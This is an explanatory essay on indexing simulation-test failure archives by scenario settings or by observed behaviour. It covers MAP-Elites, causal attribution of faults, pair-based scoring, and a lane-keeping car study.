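# Indexing a failure archive by scenario settings or by observed behaviour

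## What a failure archive is and what its axes can measure

A failure archive is a collection of test scenarios in which an automated agent performs badly, sorted into the cells of a grid. Engineers build such archives when they test driving software, robot controllers and other agents in simulation. The agent being tested, called the system under test, stays fixed. A search program changes the scenario parameters, which are the numbers that describe a scenario, such as the positions of objects on a table or the points a road runs through. A simulator then runs the agent in each new scenario. Each cell stands for one combination of values along a few axes, such as gentle bends and heavy fog, and holds at most one scenario, the one with those values in which the agent has performed worst so far.

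The tester chooses the axes. Some describe the scenario as the tester set it up, and others describe what the agent did in it. This choice determines which failures compete for the same cell and which ones the archive keeps in separate cells.

### Why testers want variety

Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, tested a robot arm that assists a person steering it with a joystick. They wanted to know how noisy the user's input can become before the robot fails. An ordinary optimiser would not answer this, because it looks only for the single scenario in which the agent does worst. They point out that the worst case here, a user who keeps pushing the joystick the wrong way, is easy to find and unlikely to happen.

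Collecting failures in bulk does not help much either, because most of them may be duplicates. The clearest count comes from fuzz testing, which feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) traced 57,142 inputs that crashed the utility program cxxfilt to the repairs developers later made, and nine repairs accounted for nearly all of the crashes. Duplicates also distorted the comparison between tools. The fuzzer AFLFast produced far more supposedly unique crashes than AFL but found only slightly more actual bugs per run, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.066).

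Driving failures similarly fall into a small number of patterns. In *Dynasto* (2026), clustering reduced roughly 200 unique failures to about 12 patterns for each driving system, most of them unsafe sideways manoeuvres or inadequate speed adjustments. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) argue that testers of learned policies should stop maximising the number of failures, because many similar car crashes reveal little about the range of wrong decisions a policy can make. Repeated failures also waste testing time, since each drive took several minutes when Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021) tested a simulated lane-keeping car in *DeepHyperion*.

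### The MAP-Elites loop

The standard way to fill an archive is an algorithm called MAP-Elites. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) presented it as a design tool that could, for instance, find the fastest robot for every combination of height and weight. *DEI* (2026) still describes it as the canonical algorithm for quality-diversity search. In each cell of the archive, testers keep the scenario that is worst for the agent rather than the best design.

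Before the search starts, it needs a score for how close the agent came to failing and a set of axes cut into intervals. For their car, Zohdinasab and colleagues took half the lane width minus the car's distance from the lane centre, at the worst moment of the drive. This score is half a lane width if the car stays perfectly centred and drops below zero if it leaves the lane, so lower is worse for the agent. To divide the axes into intervals, they multiplied each axis value by a constant and rounded down to get a whole-number cell index. The loop then runs as follows.

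1. Generate a batch of random scenarios, run the agent in each, and place each scenario in the cell that its axis values point to. If several belong in one cell, keep the worst for the agent.
2. Pick one of the filled cells at random, all of them equally likely, and copy its occupant. Researchers call the occupant an elite.
3. Change the copy a little, for example by adding small random numbers to its parameters.
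4. Run the agent in the changed scenario and record the score and the axis values.
5. If the matching cell is empty, store the scenario there. If the cell already has an occupant, replace it only when the new scenario is worse for the agent.
6. Go back to step 2 until the budget of runs is spent.

The elites are thus both the result of the search and the starting point for new solutions. Cully and Demiris (2017), in *Quality and Diversity Optimization*, describe them as stepping stones, because a mediocre solution in one cell may be a small change away from a very good one in another. In testing, a few changes can turn a road that the car barely survives into a road of a different shape on which it crashes. Cully and Demiris object that the uniform draw in step 2 spreads effort thinly once an archive grows large. Calamita, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *From Admission to Retention*, tried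 favouring parents with the traits most associated with lasting offspring, using a gridless archive on a simulated arm and two locomotion tasks. A moderate preference only matched the uniform draw, and a strong one did worse.

Researchers usually report coverage, the number or share of cells filled. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) pairs it with the QD-score, the sum of the scores of all elites. Full coverage may be impossible. Mouret and Clune explain that a cell can stay empty either because no candidate with those values exists or because the search failed to produce one.

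### Setting axes and outcome axes

*Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes how parameters lead to failure in a way that suits most driving tests. A scenario consists of a map, a mission, other road users, puddles and weather. The simulator runs the driving software in the scenario and records a trace of the vehicle's states. An automatic check then assigns a failure label for the visible symptom: collision, red-light violation, lane invasion or immobility. The failure record contains the scenario, the trace, the label and evidence about the root cause, which engineers or a language model must piece together from logs and traces. An archive axis can use the scenario, the trace or the label. Evidence about the cause is normally available only after the search has finished, if at all, so the archive's cells can only serve as a proxy for it.

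A setting axis is an axis whose value the tester can compute before the agent runs. An outcome axis is one whose value becomes available only after the run. Three examples from driving cover the usual cases:

- *Fog density* is a raw parameter. The tester writes the number into the scenario and can read it straight back.
- *The sharpest bend* is a feature derived from parameters. Zohdinasab and colleagues fit circles through each three consecutive points of the road and take the smallest radius. No single parameter contains this value, but arithmetic on the road gives it without starting the simulator. It is still a setting axis.
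- *The mean distance from the lane centre* is an outcome. It averages the car's position over the whole drive, and without a drive there is nothing to average.

A simple check is to imagine replacing the driving software. The fog and the sharpest bend stay the same, but the mean distance from the lane centre may change, because it depends on both the scenario and the agent. The difference also affects the search, because a tester can compute a setting cell before deciding whether the scenario deserves several minutes of simulation. With a raw parameter, the tester can even set the value that leads to a chosen cell and search only over the other parameters. For an outcome cell, the tester must run the simulation or trust a surrogate model, a learned predictor of what the simulator would return.

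Some axes combine both sorts of information. In *DEI*, small programs fight each other in a simulated computer memory, and one axis is a program's code length multiplied by its average lifespan in battle. Code length is known in advance, but lifespan is known only after the battles, so the product is an outcome axis. Mazouni and colleagues fix the simulator's randomness so that each scenario yields exactly one behaviour. In a noisy simulator, repeating a scenario can put it in a different outcome cell, but its setting cell stays the same.

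An archive can also have one axis of each kind. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) gives the example of a kitchen robot that moves a pot to a stove after the user has emptied it. The axes are the distance from the pot to the stove, which the tester sets, and how rational the user's observed behaviour was. If a distracted user leaves boiling water in the pot and the stove is far away, the robot drops the pot, and the scenario goes into the cell for low rationality and long distance.

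The literature has no agreed names for the two kinds, and several common names cover both.

| Source | Name for an axis | Known before the run | Known only after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouret and Clune | feature | a robot's height, weight | energy used per metre |
| Cully and Demiris | descriptor, behavioural descriptor | a creature's height, mass, number of joints | where a robot stands after three seconds of walking |
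| Fontaine and Nikolaidis | behaviour characteristic | distance between goals, disturbance of the user's path | the user's inferred rationality |
| Zohdinasab and colleagues | structural feature, behavioural feature | sharpest bend, number of turns | mean distance from the lane centre |
| Nikolaidis | measure, behaviour descriptor | distance from pot to stove | the user's observed rationality |
| Mazouni and colleagues | behavioural descriptor | none | how the policy acted |

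"Behaviour characteristic" is the name most likely to mislead. Fontaine and Nikolaidis's disturbance axis is a setting axis, although it sounds like an observation of how far a person strays from the ideal path. The person is simulated, the tester supplies the deviations as parameters, and the axis value is the square root of the sum of their squares. Their rationality axis is an outcome axis because it is estimated statistically from the robot's positions and the user's commands during the run.

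Researchers disagree about which kind of axis suits testing. Mazouni and colleagues argue that parameters such as gravity or object positions "do not behave in a specific way", so they describe each scenario by what the policy did in it. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) supports them on one point, that variety in what a search changes does not guarantee variety in behaviour. *TopoMap* (2025) instead groups tests by what it calls input features, because testers who stay in one promising region of the input space may miss different misbehaviours elsewhere. Both positions are reasonable about spread, but Mazouni and colleagues also expect that failures with different behaviour will reflect different wrong decisions. Checking this claim about causes requires a way to tell one cause from another.

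### Telling causes apart

The failure label is too coarse to distinguish failures by cause. As Cao and colleagues note, two collisions may arise from quite different interactions between road users. Under a stricter criterion, two failures are causally distinct if different mechanisms produce them, so that repairing one mechanism leaves the other failure in place. If one repair removes both, they share a cause.

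*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* applied this criterion literally by building 812 successive versions of cxxfilt, running every crashing input on every version, and assigning each input to the change that stopped it from crashing. Its team also inspected those changes by hand and split one bundle of edits into five separate fixes. *FuzzerAid* (2022) uses the same criterion with developers' patches. Both require the repair to be minimal. Without this condition, replacing the whole program would count as a single repair for every failure, and they would all look like one.

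Fontaine and Nikolaidis found that their robot arm got stuck at the wrong bottle in two quite different situations. In one, the user's input was very noisy; in the other, the user steered almost perfectly, but one bottle stood close behind the other. Removing a single term from the robot's cost function fixed both failures, so by the repair test they have a common cause, even though they are far apart on the axis for user noise.

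Neural networks are harder because they have no faulty line of code to correct. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) used retraining as the repair. The study grouped misclassified images into clusters, retrained two image classifiers on 85% of one cluster together with the original training data, and tested them on the remaining 15%. Averaged over the ten largest clusters, the retrained networks correctly classified 67% and 69% of the held-out images, all of which had been misclassified before retraining. On the other clusters the figures were 28% and 30%. The gap supports the grouping, but the repair was not minimal, since it also fixed more than a quarter of supposedly unrelated failures. It is therefore hard to tell whether two failures of a learned agent share a cause. Cao and colleagues instead compare execution traces and review them by hand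 to judge whether a mechanism has recurred, which is more practical for a full driving system but gives weaker evidence than a repair.

Once testers know the causes, they can see whether a grid has split failures with one cause across several cells or merged failures with different causes into one cell, where the archive keeps only one of them. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* found both errors in a popular method that sorts crashes by the last three functions active when the program stopped. The method produced 595 groups for nine bugs, and one bug was spread over 362 of them. About 16% of the groups contained crashes from more than one bug. The rarest bug had two crashing inputs and no group of its own, so a tester who kept one crash per group could have lost it. This method sorted crashes by what the program did while running, so an outcome axis can still produce both errors.

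Splitting makes engineers investigate the same fault repeatedly and inflates the count of findings. Merging can delete the only example of a fault, leaving no trace of it in the finished archive.

### Two questions about any archive

Checking whether the cells match causes requires repairing the faults, or at least diagnosing the failures carefully, and few testers do either. Coverage cannot replace this check, because a filled cell may hold a scenario that the agent survived. Zohdinasab and colleagues therefore count the cells containing a failure separately, but even that count does not show how many faults caused the failures.

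Testing whether the archive helps to find new failures requires a comparison with another search, given the same number of runs or the same computing time. Random sampling is the usual baseline, but it can be a weak one because evenly sampled parameters often bunch together in a few cells. The measure also needs care, since counting along certain axes favours a search that was steered along those same axes. An archive can help to find new failures and still do badly on the other question. For example, a grid of road shapes might scatter one steering fault over ten cells and still supply ten useful starting points from which to reach a different fault.

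## A worked example with two known faults

The drives in this example are invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. We know the causes of the failures in advance, unlike those of real driving failures, so readers can compare an archive's cells with the right answer.

A simulated car drives round a single bend in fog. The tester sets the curvature of the bend and the density of the fog, each at one of four levels, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 setting cells. Curvature 1 is a gentle bend and curvature 4 a very sharp one. Fog 1 is almost clear air and fog 4 is thick. The driving software has two faults.

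- *Fault A, steering reaches its limit.* At curvature 4 the bend demands more steering than the software can command. The car turns the wheel as far as it will go and still drifts wide, whatever the fog.
- *Fault B, lane markings not seen.* At fog 4 the camera loses the markings. The software has no bend to follow and holds the wheel almost straight, however gentle the bend.

Both faults send the car over the outer edge of the lane, so the automatic check labels both as lane departures. The simulator stops each drive when the car crosses the edge, which gives every failure the same score. In all other drives, the car stays in its lane.

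Both faults are plausible. *Limitations*, a page in the openpilot driver-assistance system's documentation, states that the software can apply only limited steering torque in sharp curves. It also lists fog and unclear lane markings among the conditions in which the steering function may not work as intended.

### Seven failing cells for two faults

Once every setting cell is filled, the archive looks like this. The letters show which fault caused each failure. The tester would not know this and would see only seven lane departures.

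| | Curvature 1 | Curvature 2 | Curvature 3 | Curvature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog 4 | B | B | B | A and B |
| Fog 3 | safe | safe | safe | A |
| Fog 2 | safe | safe | safe | A |
| Fog 1 | safe | safe | safe | A |

This is splitting. An engineer who opened one investigation per failing cell would open seven, and two repairs would settle them all.

Grouping failing cells that touch is an obvious remedy, but here it reduces seven findings to one when there are two faults. The seven cells form a connected L, which runs from the gentle bend in thick fog along the top row to the corner and then down the right-hand column. Without the corner cell, the two arms would meet only diagonally, and a rule that required a shared edge would return two regions, one for each fault.

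A person looking at the map might well do better than the rule. One arm covers the sharpest bend with any amount of fog and the other covers the thickest fog with any bend, which already suggests two explanations. In general, setting axes have the advantage that a failure's position shows the engineer which conditions to recreate. This advantage is much harder to use when an archive has more than two axes, or when the condition that matters is not among them.

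### The corner cell

On the sharpest bend in the thickest fog, either fault alone is enough to make the car leave its lane. If engineers repair only the steering limit, the software still cannot detect the lane. If they repair only the camera, the software detects the bend and turns the wheel to its limit, but the car still leaves the lane. Each repair on its own removes three of the seven failures, but this one remains both times, so the repair test does not give it a single cause.

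*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses the same difficulty in the "but-for" test used in law, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy had not thrown, so her throw fails the test even though it caused the bottle to break.

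One answer is to treat the two faults as a joint cause. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) considers a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have been enough to start, and concludes that the two together are the cause and neither is a cause alone. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for lightning and an arsonist, and assigns each a responsibility of one half.

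The log of the corner drive supports a more precise answer. It shows that the software never turned the wheel to the limit, because it never detected the bend. Fault B made the car leave its lane, and fault A was a backup cause, like Billy's rock. Halpern handles such cases by changing the suspected cause while holding chosen other facts at their actual values. If we hold the steering below its limit, as it was in the drive, and restore the camera's view, the car stays in its lane. Fault B therefore counts as the cause of this failure, and fault A does not. This is a sensible account of what happened, but if an engineer relied on it and repaired only the camera, the car would leave the lane again when the scenario was rerun.

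The order of repairs can also affect which fault a failure is attributed to. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* attributed each crash to the change that stopped it. Under that rule, the corner failure would be attributed to whichever fault the engineers repaired second. Any score that compares cells with causes is safer if it excludes the corner failure, which leaves six unambiguous failures, three for each fault.

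### Indexing the same failures by outcome

Now suppose the tester uses one outcome axis, the side on which the car left the lane. All seven failures belong in the outer-edge cell, which holds only one scenario. Since all failures score the same, later ones cannot replace the first.

Suppose the first scenario to fill the cell is a gentle bend in thick fog. Later the search tries the sharpest bend in clear air. The car runs out of steering, which is fault A, but the archive discards the scenario because its cell is already full. The finished archive contains one failure, and nothing in it points to a second fault. A tester who repairs the camera and repeats the whole search will then find fault A. Only the corner scenario would expose both faults if it occupied the cell, because it would still fail after the first repair.

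Adding steering effort as a second outcome axis solves the problem. Steering effort is the largest share of the available steering that the car used during the drive. It is full in the three unambiguous failures from fault A and almost zero in the three from fault B, so the archive has two failing cells, one per fault. The corner failure falls in fault B's cell because the wheel stayed nearly straight in that drive too.

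This example does not show that outcome axes work better in general, because steering effort was chosen with the faults already known. If the software reacted to lost markings by jerking the wheel to full lock at the last moment, both faults would show full effort and fall in the same cell again.

Setting axes can also separate the two faults, given the same hindsight. Suppose the tester divides curvature and fog into two intervals each, levels 1 to 3 and level 4. Of the four resulting cells, one is safe, one holds only failures from fault A, one holds only failures from fault B, and one holds the corner where both settings are at level 4. If the tester instead puts both cuts between levels 2 and 3, curvature 4 with fog 3 (fault A) shares a cell with curvature 3 with fog 4 (fault B), and the archive can keep only one of them. The position of the cuts can therefore matter as much as whether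 the axes describe the scenario or the drive.

### Scoring an archive by pairs

Song, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Investigation on Failure Clustering in Parallel Debugging*, used a score that puts splitting and merging on one scale. They wanted to sort a program's failed tests into groups, one per fault, so that several developers could work at once. To check a grouping, they took every pair of failed tests and checked whether the grouping put the two together and whether the two have the same fault. *SURE* (2023), a later study of failure grouping, uses the same pair-based scores and calls them classical.

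Six failures form 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs. In the example, three pairs share fault A and three share fault B, so 6 pairs have a common cause and 9 do not. Three counts then matter:

- *SS*, the pairs that share a cell and a cause.
- *SD*, the pairs that share a cell but have different causes, which measures merging.
- *DS*, the pairs in different cells with the same cause, which measures splitting.

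The Jaccard coefficient is SS / (SS + SD + DS). It is 1 if the cells match the causes exactly and 0 if no pair with a common cause shares a cell.

| Axes | Cells holding the six failures | SS | SD | DS | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature and fog, four levels each | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Curvature and fog, each cut between 2 and 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.29 |
| Exit side | 1 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 0.40 |
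| Exit side and steering effort | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Curvature and fog, each cut between 3 and 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Grouping failures by the 16 setting cells joins none of the 15 pairs. Grouping by exit side joins all 15, of which 6 are correct. Grouping by both exit side and steering effort joins the 6 correct pairs and no others.

On the single-number score, exit side gets 0.40 and the full setting grid gets 0, even though the grid kept examples of both faults and exit side lost one. If pairs that an archive rightly keeps apart also count as successes, the order reverses, and the setting grid gets 9 of 15 pairs right while exit side gets 6. Neither formula reflects that merging can delete a fault while splitting only wastes an engineer's time, so it is better to report SD and DS separately.

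Song and colleagues also use the Fowlkes–Mallows index, the square root of the product of SS / (SS + SD) and SS / (SS + DS). The index is 0.63 for exit side. In the full setting grid, no two failures share a cell, so the first fraction is 0/0 and the index is undefined unless one adopts a convention.

A finished archive holds at most one scenario per cell, so no two scenarios in it share a cell, and SS and SD are always zero. To compute the score, testers must therefore log every failing run and the cell it maps to, including the runs that the archive discarded.

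Getting the number of groups right is hard even for methods designed to do it. Song and colleagues tested 35 formulas that rank a program's statements by how suspicious they look, given which tests executed them. They then grouped failures with similar rankings. The formula they rated best produced the right number of groups for 265 of 1,060 faulty programs. They scored only the programs for which the number of groups was right. That filter would have excluded both the full setting grid and the exit-side archive from scoring.

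Their small demonstration program shows why merging also hurts diagnosis. The program is meant to multiply the two smaller of three numbers, but two faulty lines make it return a wrong product in six of ten tests. Pooling all six failures put one faulty line first in the list of suspects and the other seventh. Separating the failures correctly put each faulty line at the top of its own list, one of them in a tie. As with the car, both faults produced the same symptom, and a record of the execution was enough to tell them apart.

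### Filling cells with random draws

Suppose the tester draws curvature and fog at random, with all 16 cells equally likely. When *k* cells are filled, the next run finds an empty one with probability (16 − *k*)/16, so filling another cell takes 16/(16 − *k*) runs on average. Filling all 16 cells therefore takes an average of 16 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/16) = 16 × 3.38, or about 54 runs. The first eight cells take about 11 of these, and the last cell takes 16.

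A sensible tester would not do it this way, since 16 runs are enough to try each combination once. Mouret and Clune concede that MAP-Elites is unnecessary wherever one can step directly through the feature space. Finding the two faults is not the difficulty in this example, and it takes even fewer runs. Each fault has three of the 16 cells to itself, so random draws produce an unambiguous failure of each kind after eight runs on average.

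Outcome cells are different because the tester cannot write an outcome into the scenario. Suppose the scenario also includes the car's speed, its position on entry and a dozen other numbers, and the tester wants to fill a rare outcome cell in which the car leaves by the inner edge at full steering effort. If 1 random draw in 1,000 lands in that cell, random testing needs 1,000 runs on average to fill it.

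### Elites as stepping stones

An archive can shorten the wait for the rare outcome if one of its elites can serve as a stepping stone to it. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) adds that stepping stones need not look more and more like the final result, and that nobody knows in advance which ones will be useful. This is the argument for keeping an elite in every cell, including those that seem uninteresting.

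Suppose the neighbouring cell holds departures by the inner edge at moderate steering effort, and 1 random draw in 40 lands in it. Suppose also that 1 in 50 mutations of its occupant reaches the rare cell. The tester draws at random until the neighbouring cell is occupied, which takes 40 runs on average. If five cells are occupied by then, MAP-Elites picks the neighbouring cell's occupant as the parent in one run out of five, and one in 50 of those runs succeeds, so each run has a 1/5 × 1/50 = 1/250 chance of reaching the rare cell. The expected total is 40 + 250 = 290 runs, compared with 1,000 for random draws.

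The calculation makes the simplifying assumptions that the other four elites never lead to the rare cell, that no more cells fill up in the meantime, and that any worse scenario replacing the neighbour's occupant is an equally good parent. The opening phase also needs to be long enough to find the neighbour. A fixed batch of 40 random runs would miss it about 36% of the time, and the search would then have to reach it by mutation as well.

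Bossek and Sudholt (2023) prove bounds using the same kind of product in *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*. Their solutions are strings of *n* zeros and ones, and each cell collects the strings with a given number of ones. To bound the wait for the next cell, they multiply the chance of picking the right parent by the chance that its mutation succeeds, and take the inverse. Summing these bounds over all cells produces the same series as the random draws above, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, and shows that the expected time grows no faster than *n*² log *n*.

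The total also depends on choosing parents with equal probability. *Scaling Policy Gradient Quality-Diversity with Massive Parallelization via Behavioral Variations* (2025) still gives this as the rule for MAP-Elites. Cully and Demiris object to it and report a selection rule that outperformed every other algorithm in their tests. In the example, picking the neighbour half the time would reduce the total to 40 + 100 = 140 runs, but the tester does not know which elite is useful.

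Experiments offer some support for the idea that elites make useful parents for nearby cells. Mouret and Clune traced the parents of elites in an archive of small neural networks and found that most came from nearby cells, and none in their sample came from more than halfway across the map. Some of the best elites had parents a medium distance away. The four complete lines of descent they followed often passed through many regions, so a search confined to one region might have missed the elites these lines led to.

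Qian, Xue and Wang (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, isolate the effect of cells mathematically. They compare MAP-Elites with a search that can hold the same number of solutions and uses the same mutations, but in which a new solution can replace the worst one anywhere. On some instances of two hard selection problems, the search without cells needs exponential time to reach even a modest standard, while MAP-Elites is guaranteed to reach a much better one in polynomial time. The result does not show that MAP-Elites beats random draws, because the comparison is only with a search that looks at nothing but the score.

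In the first of these problems, choosing a limited number of items, the archive axis is the number of items chosen. Anyone can count them before evaluating the solution, so this is a setting axis by the definitions used here, as is the number of ones in Bossek and Sudholt's strings. Stepping stones depend on whether small changes to an elite lead from one cell to the next, not on whether the axes are outcome axes.

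### When mutations from the neighbour rarely succeed

If the archive has *N* filled cells and mutations from the neighbour succeed at a rate of *q*, the expected total in the example is 40 + *N*/*q* runs. Random draws need 1,000 runs regardless of the archive.

| Mutations from the neighbour that succeed | Runs with 5 filled cells | Runs with 20 filled cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90 | 240 |
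| 1 in 50 | 290 | 1,040 |
| 1 in 200 | 1,040 | 4,040 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,040 | 20,040 |

With five filled cells, the search loses its advantage over random testing once fewer than about 1 in 192 mutations of the neighbour succeed. At 1 in 1,000, mutating the neighbour is no better than a fresh random draw, and the search is five times slower than random testing because four out of five runs mutate elites that never lead to a success.

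A larger archive has the same effect. At the original rate of 1 in 50, the archive loses its lead at 20 filled cells. A full grid of 16 curvature and fog cells would need 40 + 800 = 840 runs, assuming it still contained the useful parent. A setting grid loses that parent if a worse scenario with the same curvature and fog displaces it. Extra cells are worth adding if they supply additional routes to the rare outcome, but this calculation excludes that possibility.

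Bossek and Sudholt show how success rates can fall sharply when cells are wide. If each cell spans *k* different counts of ones, a mutation may have to flip *k* bits at once to reach the next cell. For *k* = 3, the bound on the time to fill the grid grows with the fourth power of the string length. Improving the elites can make this worse, because when the score rewards ones, each cell's elite moves towards the most ones its cell allows and away from the neighbouring cell with fewer. In testing, the equivalent would be an elite that fails ever more badly in one way and becomes a poorer starting point for finding failures of another kind.

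A tester can limit the number of wasted runs by making every second run a fresh random draw. Finding the rare cell then takes at most about 2,000 runs on average, even if the neighbour is useless.

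## A lane-keeping car mapped by road shape and by driving behaviour

In 2021, Zohdinasab and colleagues ran the same search on the same simulated car with both kinds of axis. One grid described only the road, one only the driving, and three mixed the two. Few experiments compare setting and outcome axes more directly. A doctoral thesis repeated part of the work three years later with a modified search.

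### The car, the roads and the score

The system under test is a neural network that predicts a steering angle from the car's camera images. It uses a design called DAVE-2 from the chip maker NVIDIA. The team trained it to imitate the autopilot of BeamNG, a driving simulator. The autopilot calculates the best angle from the exact geometry of the road. It drove 30 random roads at up to 15 miles per hour to supply the training images.

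Only the shape of the road changes from one scenario to the next. The car always drives in the right-hand lane of a two-lane asphalt road across grass, on a clear day. Each road is a smooth curve through ten control points. The first has a fixed position, and each of the others is initially placed 25 metres from the one before. To mutate a road, the search program shifts control points by small random amounts. It tries again if the new road crosses itself, extends outside a square of fixed size, or starts and ends at the same point.

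The score is the car's smallest clearance from the lane edge during a drive. The team measured the car's position from its centre of mass, so a drive counts as a failure only when about half the car is over the line.

The search tool, DeepHyperion, is ordinary MAP-Elites except in how it selects its starting roads. It generates and tests 40 random roads, then starts with the 24 that lie furthest apart on the grid.

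### How people chose the axes

The four researchers began with a pilot round in which each of them described pictures of 20 roads from a set of 40, so that two people saw every road. They could invent their own descriptions and gave each one a value on a short scale. They met afterwards to settle any disagreement of more than one step.

This produced three qualities: how smooth the bends are, how complex the road is and how many compass directions it covers. Two people's ratings of the same road were within one step of each other 95.8% of the time for smoothness, 87.5% for complexity and 89.5% for direction. The team members then rated another 400 roads, 100 each.

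They then tried several formulas for each quality and kept the one whose values correlated best with the ratings. For smoothness this was the radius of the sharpest bend, with a correlation of 0.58. For complexity it was the number of turns (0.63), where a turn is any change of direction of more than 5° between consecutive road segments. For direction it was the number of 10° sectors that the road points into (0.66). These correlations are moderate. The sharpest bend accounts for about a third of the variation in the smoothness ratings (0.58² = 0.34), so a grid built on it only loosely matches how smooth the roads looked to people.

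The two outcome axes came from earlier work on measuring the quality of automated driving. *Steering variation* is the standard deviation of the steering angle during the drive. *Lateral position* is the car's average position within its lane.

This is a sensible way to find axes that people can read. The people who rated the roads saw drawings with boxes marking the car, and the correlations measured agreement with their descriptions. But both kinds of axis were chosen without considering whether two failures with the same mechanism would land near each other.

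### Total failures follow one axis

The team combined four of the measures into five pairs and left out the direction count. Each pair had ten runs of ten hours.

| Axes | Kinds of axis | Failures per run |
|---|---|---|
| Turn count and steering variation | setting and outcome | 139.8 ± 64.0 |
| Turn count and sharpest bend | both setting | 142.9 ± 59.5 |
| Sharpest bend and lateral position | setting and outcome | 161.3 ± 43.5 |
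| Steering variation and lateral position | both outcome | 183.0 ± 87.1 |
| Turn count and lateral position | setting and outcome | 213.0 ± 87.6 |

The order depends on lateral position, since the three pairs that include it have the three highest totals. Outcome axes as such did not guide the search better, since the pair with two of them did not come first and the pair with none did not come last. The effect of lateral position is clearest in the pairs with turn count. Pairing turn count with steering variation rather than sharpest bend changes the total by about 3 failures, while pairing it with lateral position rather than sharpest bend adds 70.

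The spreads are wide, however. The team tested DeepHyperion's results against those of rival tools but did not test the pairs against each other. A rough check is possible if we take the figures after ± to be standard deviations over the ten runs. The *t* value divides the difference between two averages by its standard error. For the pure behaviour pair against the pure road pair it is

(183.0 − 142.9) / √(87.1²/10 + 59.5²/10) = 40.1 / 33.4 = 1.2.

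With ten runs on each side, *t* has to reach about 2.1 to pass the usual 5% threshold, so this difference could easily be chance. Comparing the mixed pair of turn count and lateral position with the road pair gives *t* = 70.1 / 33.5 = 2.09, just short of the threshold. Pooling the three pairs that include lateral position (185.8 failures on average) and comparing them with the two that do not (141.4) gives a *t* of about 2.3. That would pass, but the grouping came from the same data, so a new experiment would have to confirm the result.

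These totals also count every failing drive, so if the car leaves its lane on ten slightly different versions of one road, that counts as ten failures.

### Failing cells and the size of the grid

Counting the cells that contain a failure removes some of these repeats. The pure behaviour pair looks much stronger by this measure. It filled 111.8 cells on average, 53.4 of them with failures, while the weakest of the five pairs averaged 10.5 cells with failures.

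The grids are not the same size, though. After the runs, the team rescaled every axis to at most 25 intervals. Steering variation and lateral position can use all 25, which allows 625 cells. Turn count takes only whole numbers, which run from 0 to 8 in the maps Zohdinasab later published for the same car in *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems* (2024). With nine values on that axis, the grid has at most 9 × 25 = 225 cells. The pair that produced the most failures therefore had about a third as many cells as the behaviour pair.

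A finer grid also produces a higher count of findings when nothing else changes. The behaviour pair's 183 failures come to about 3.4 per failing cell. If several neighbouring cells contain the same fault at slightly different steering variations, the archive has split one fault across them, and the count of 53.4 failing cells overstates the variety. The count would be the same if each cell contained a different fault and the variety were real.

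The opposite error is also possible on the road axes. The radius of the sharpest bend has no sign, so a left-hand bend and an equally tight right-hand bend get the same value. If a network had learned only one of these bends badly, its failures there would share cells with quite different failures.

### Where the car fails most of the time

An elite shows that the car can fail in a cell, but not how often it does. Zohdinasab and colleagues therefore made a second kind of map from every drive in the search, including those the archive discarded. For each cell, they calculated the share of drives that failed. They marked a cell as high-failure if this share was above 0.8 and the lower end of its confidence interval was above 0.65.

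The second condition guards against cells with very few drives. For a cell in which all *n* drives failed, the lower end of the Wilson interval is *n*/(*n* + 3.84) at the usual 95% level. Seven failures out of seven give 0.646, which is just too low, and eight out of eight give 0.68, which is enough. A cell with one safe drive needs at least 13 drives to qualify.

Two of the driving maps had a clear high-failure region. On the map of lateral position and steering variation, the car tended to fail when it drove close to the edge of the lane and changed its steering a lot. On the map of lateral position and sharpest bend, it tended to fail when it drove close to the edge on a road with a very sharp bend. The map of turn count and sharpest bend had no such region. The team concluded that this "may indicate" that behavioural features are more useful for characterising the conditions behind a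 failure.

The caution is justified because both maps with a clear region include lateral position. A result about that axis could again be mistaken for a result about outcome axes in general.

In a counterexample from the same study, the team tested a network that reads handwritten digits, using maps of how bold, tilted and broken up the strokes were. All three measures come from the image alone, so they are setting axes, and every map had several high-failure regions. Thin digits that leaned left, for instance, were very likely to be misread. The confidence condition was much easier to satisfy for these maps, because classifying an image takes milliseconds and each run produced between about 1,200 and 7,300 failures. Even so, the maps show that setting axes can pick out where a system fails if the features suit the problem.

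Road shape is informative for the car too. Zohdinasab illustrates the method with a small map of road complexity and smoothness, on which the car has trouble on sharp bends however many turns the road has. This is consistent with the missing high-failure region because the map shows elites, and a search can find a failing road in every sharp-bend cell even if the car handles many other roads in the same cells. The pattern resembles the invented car's steering fault, which filled the whole column for the sharpest bend. If a single weakness explains the trouble here too, the map has divided it among several cells by turn count.

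### What lateral position measures

Zohdinasab and colleagues contradict themselves about the lateral position axis. They define lateral position as the mean distance between the centre of the car and the centre of the lane, so a car near the edge should have a high value. But when they describe the failure maps, they say that cars near the edge have lower values.

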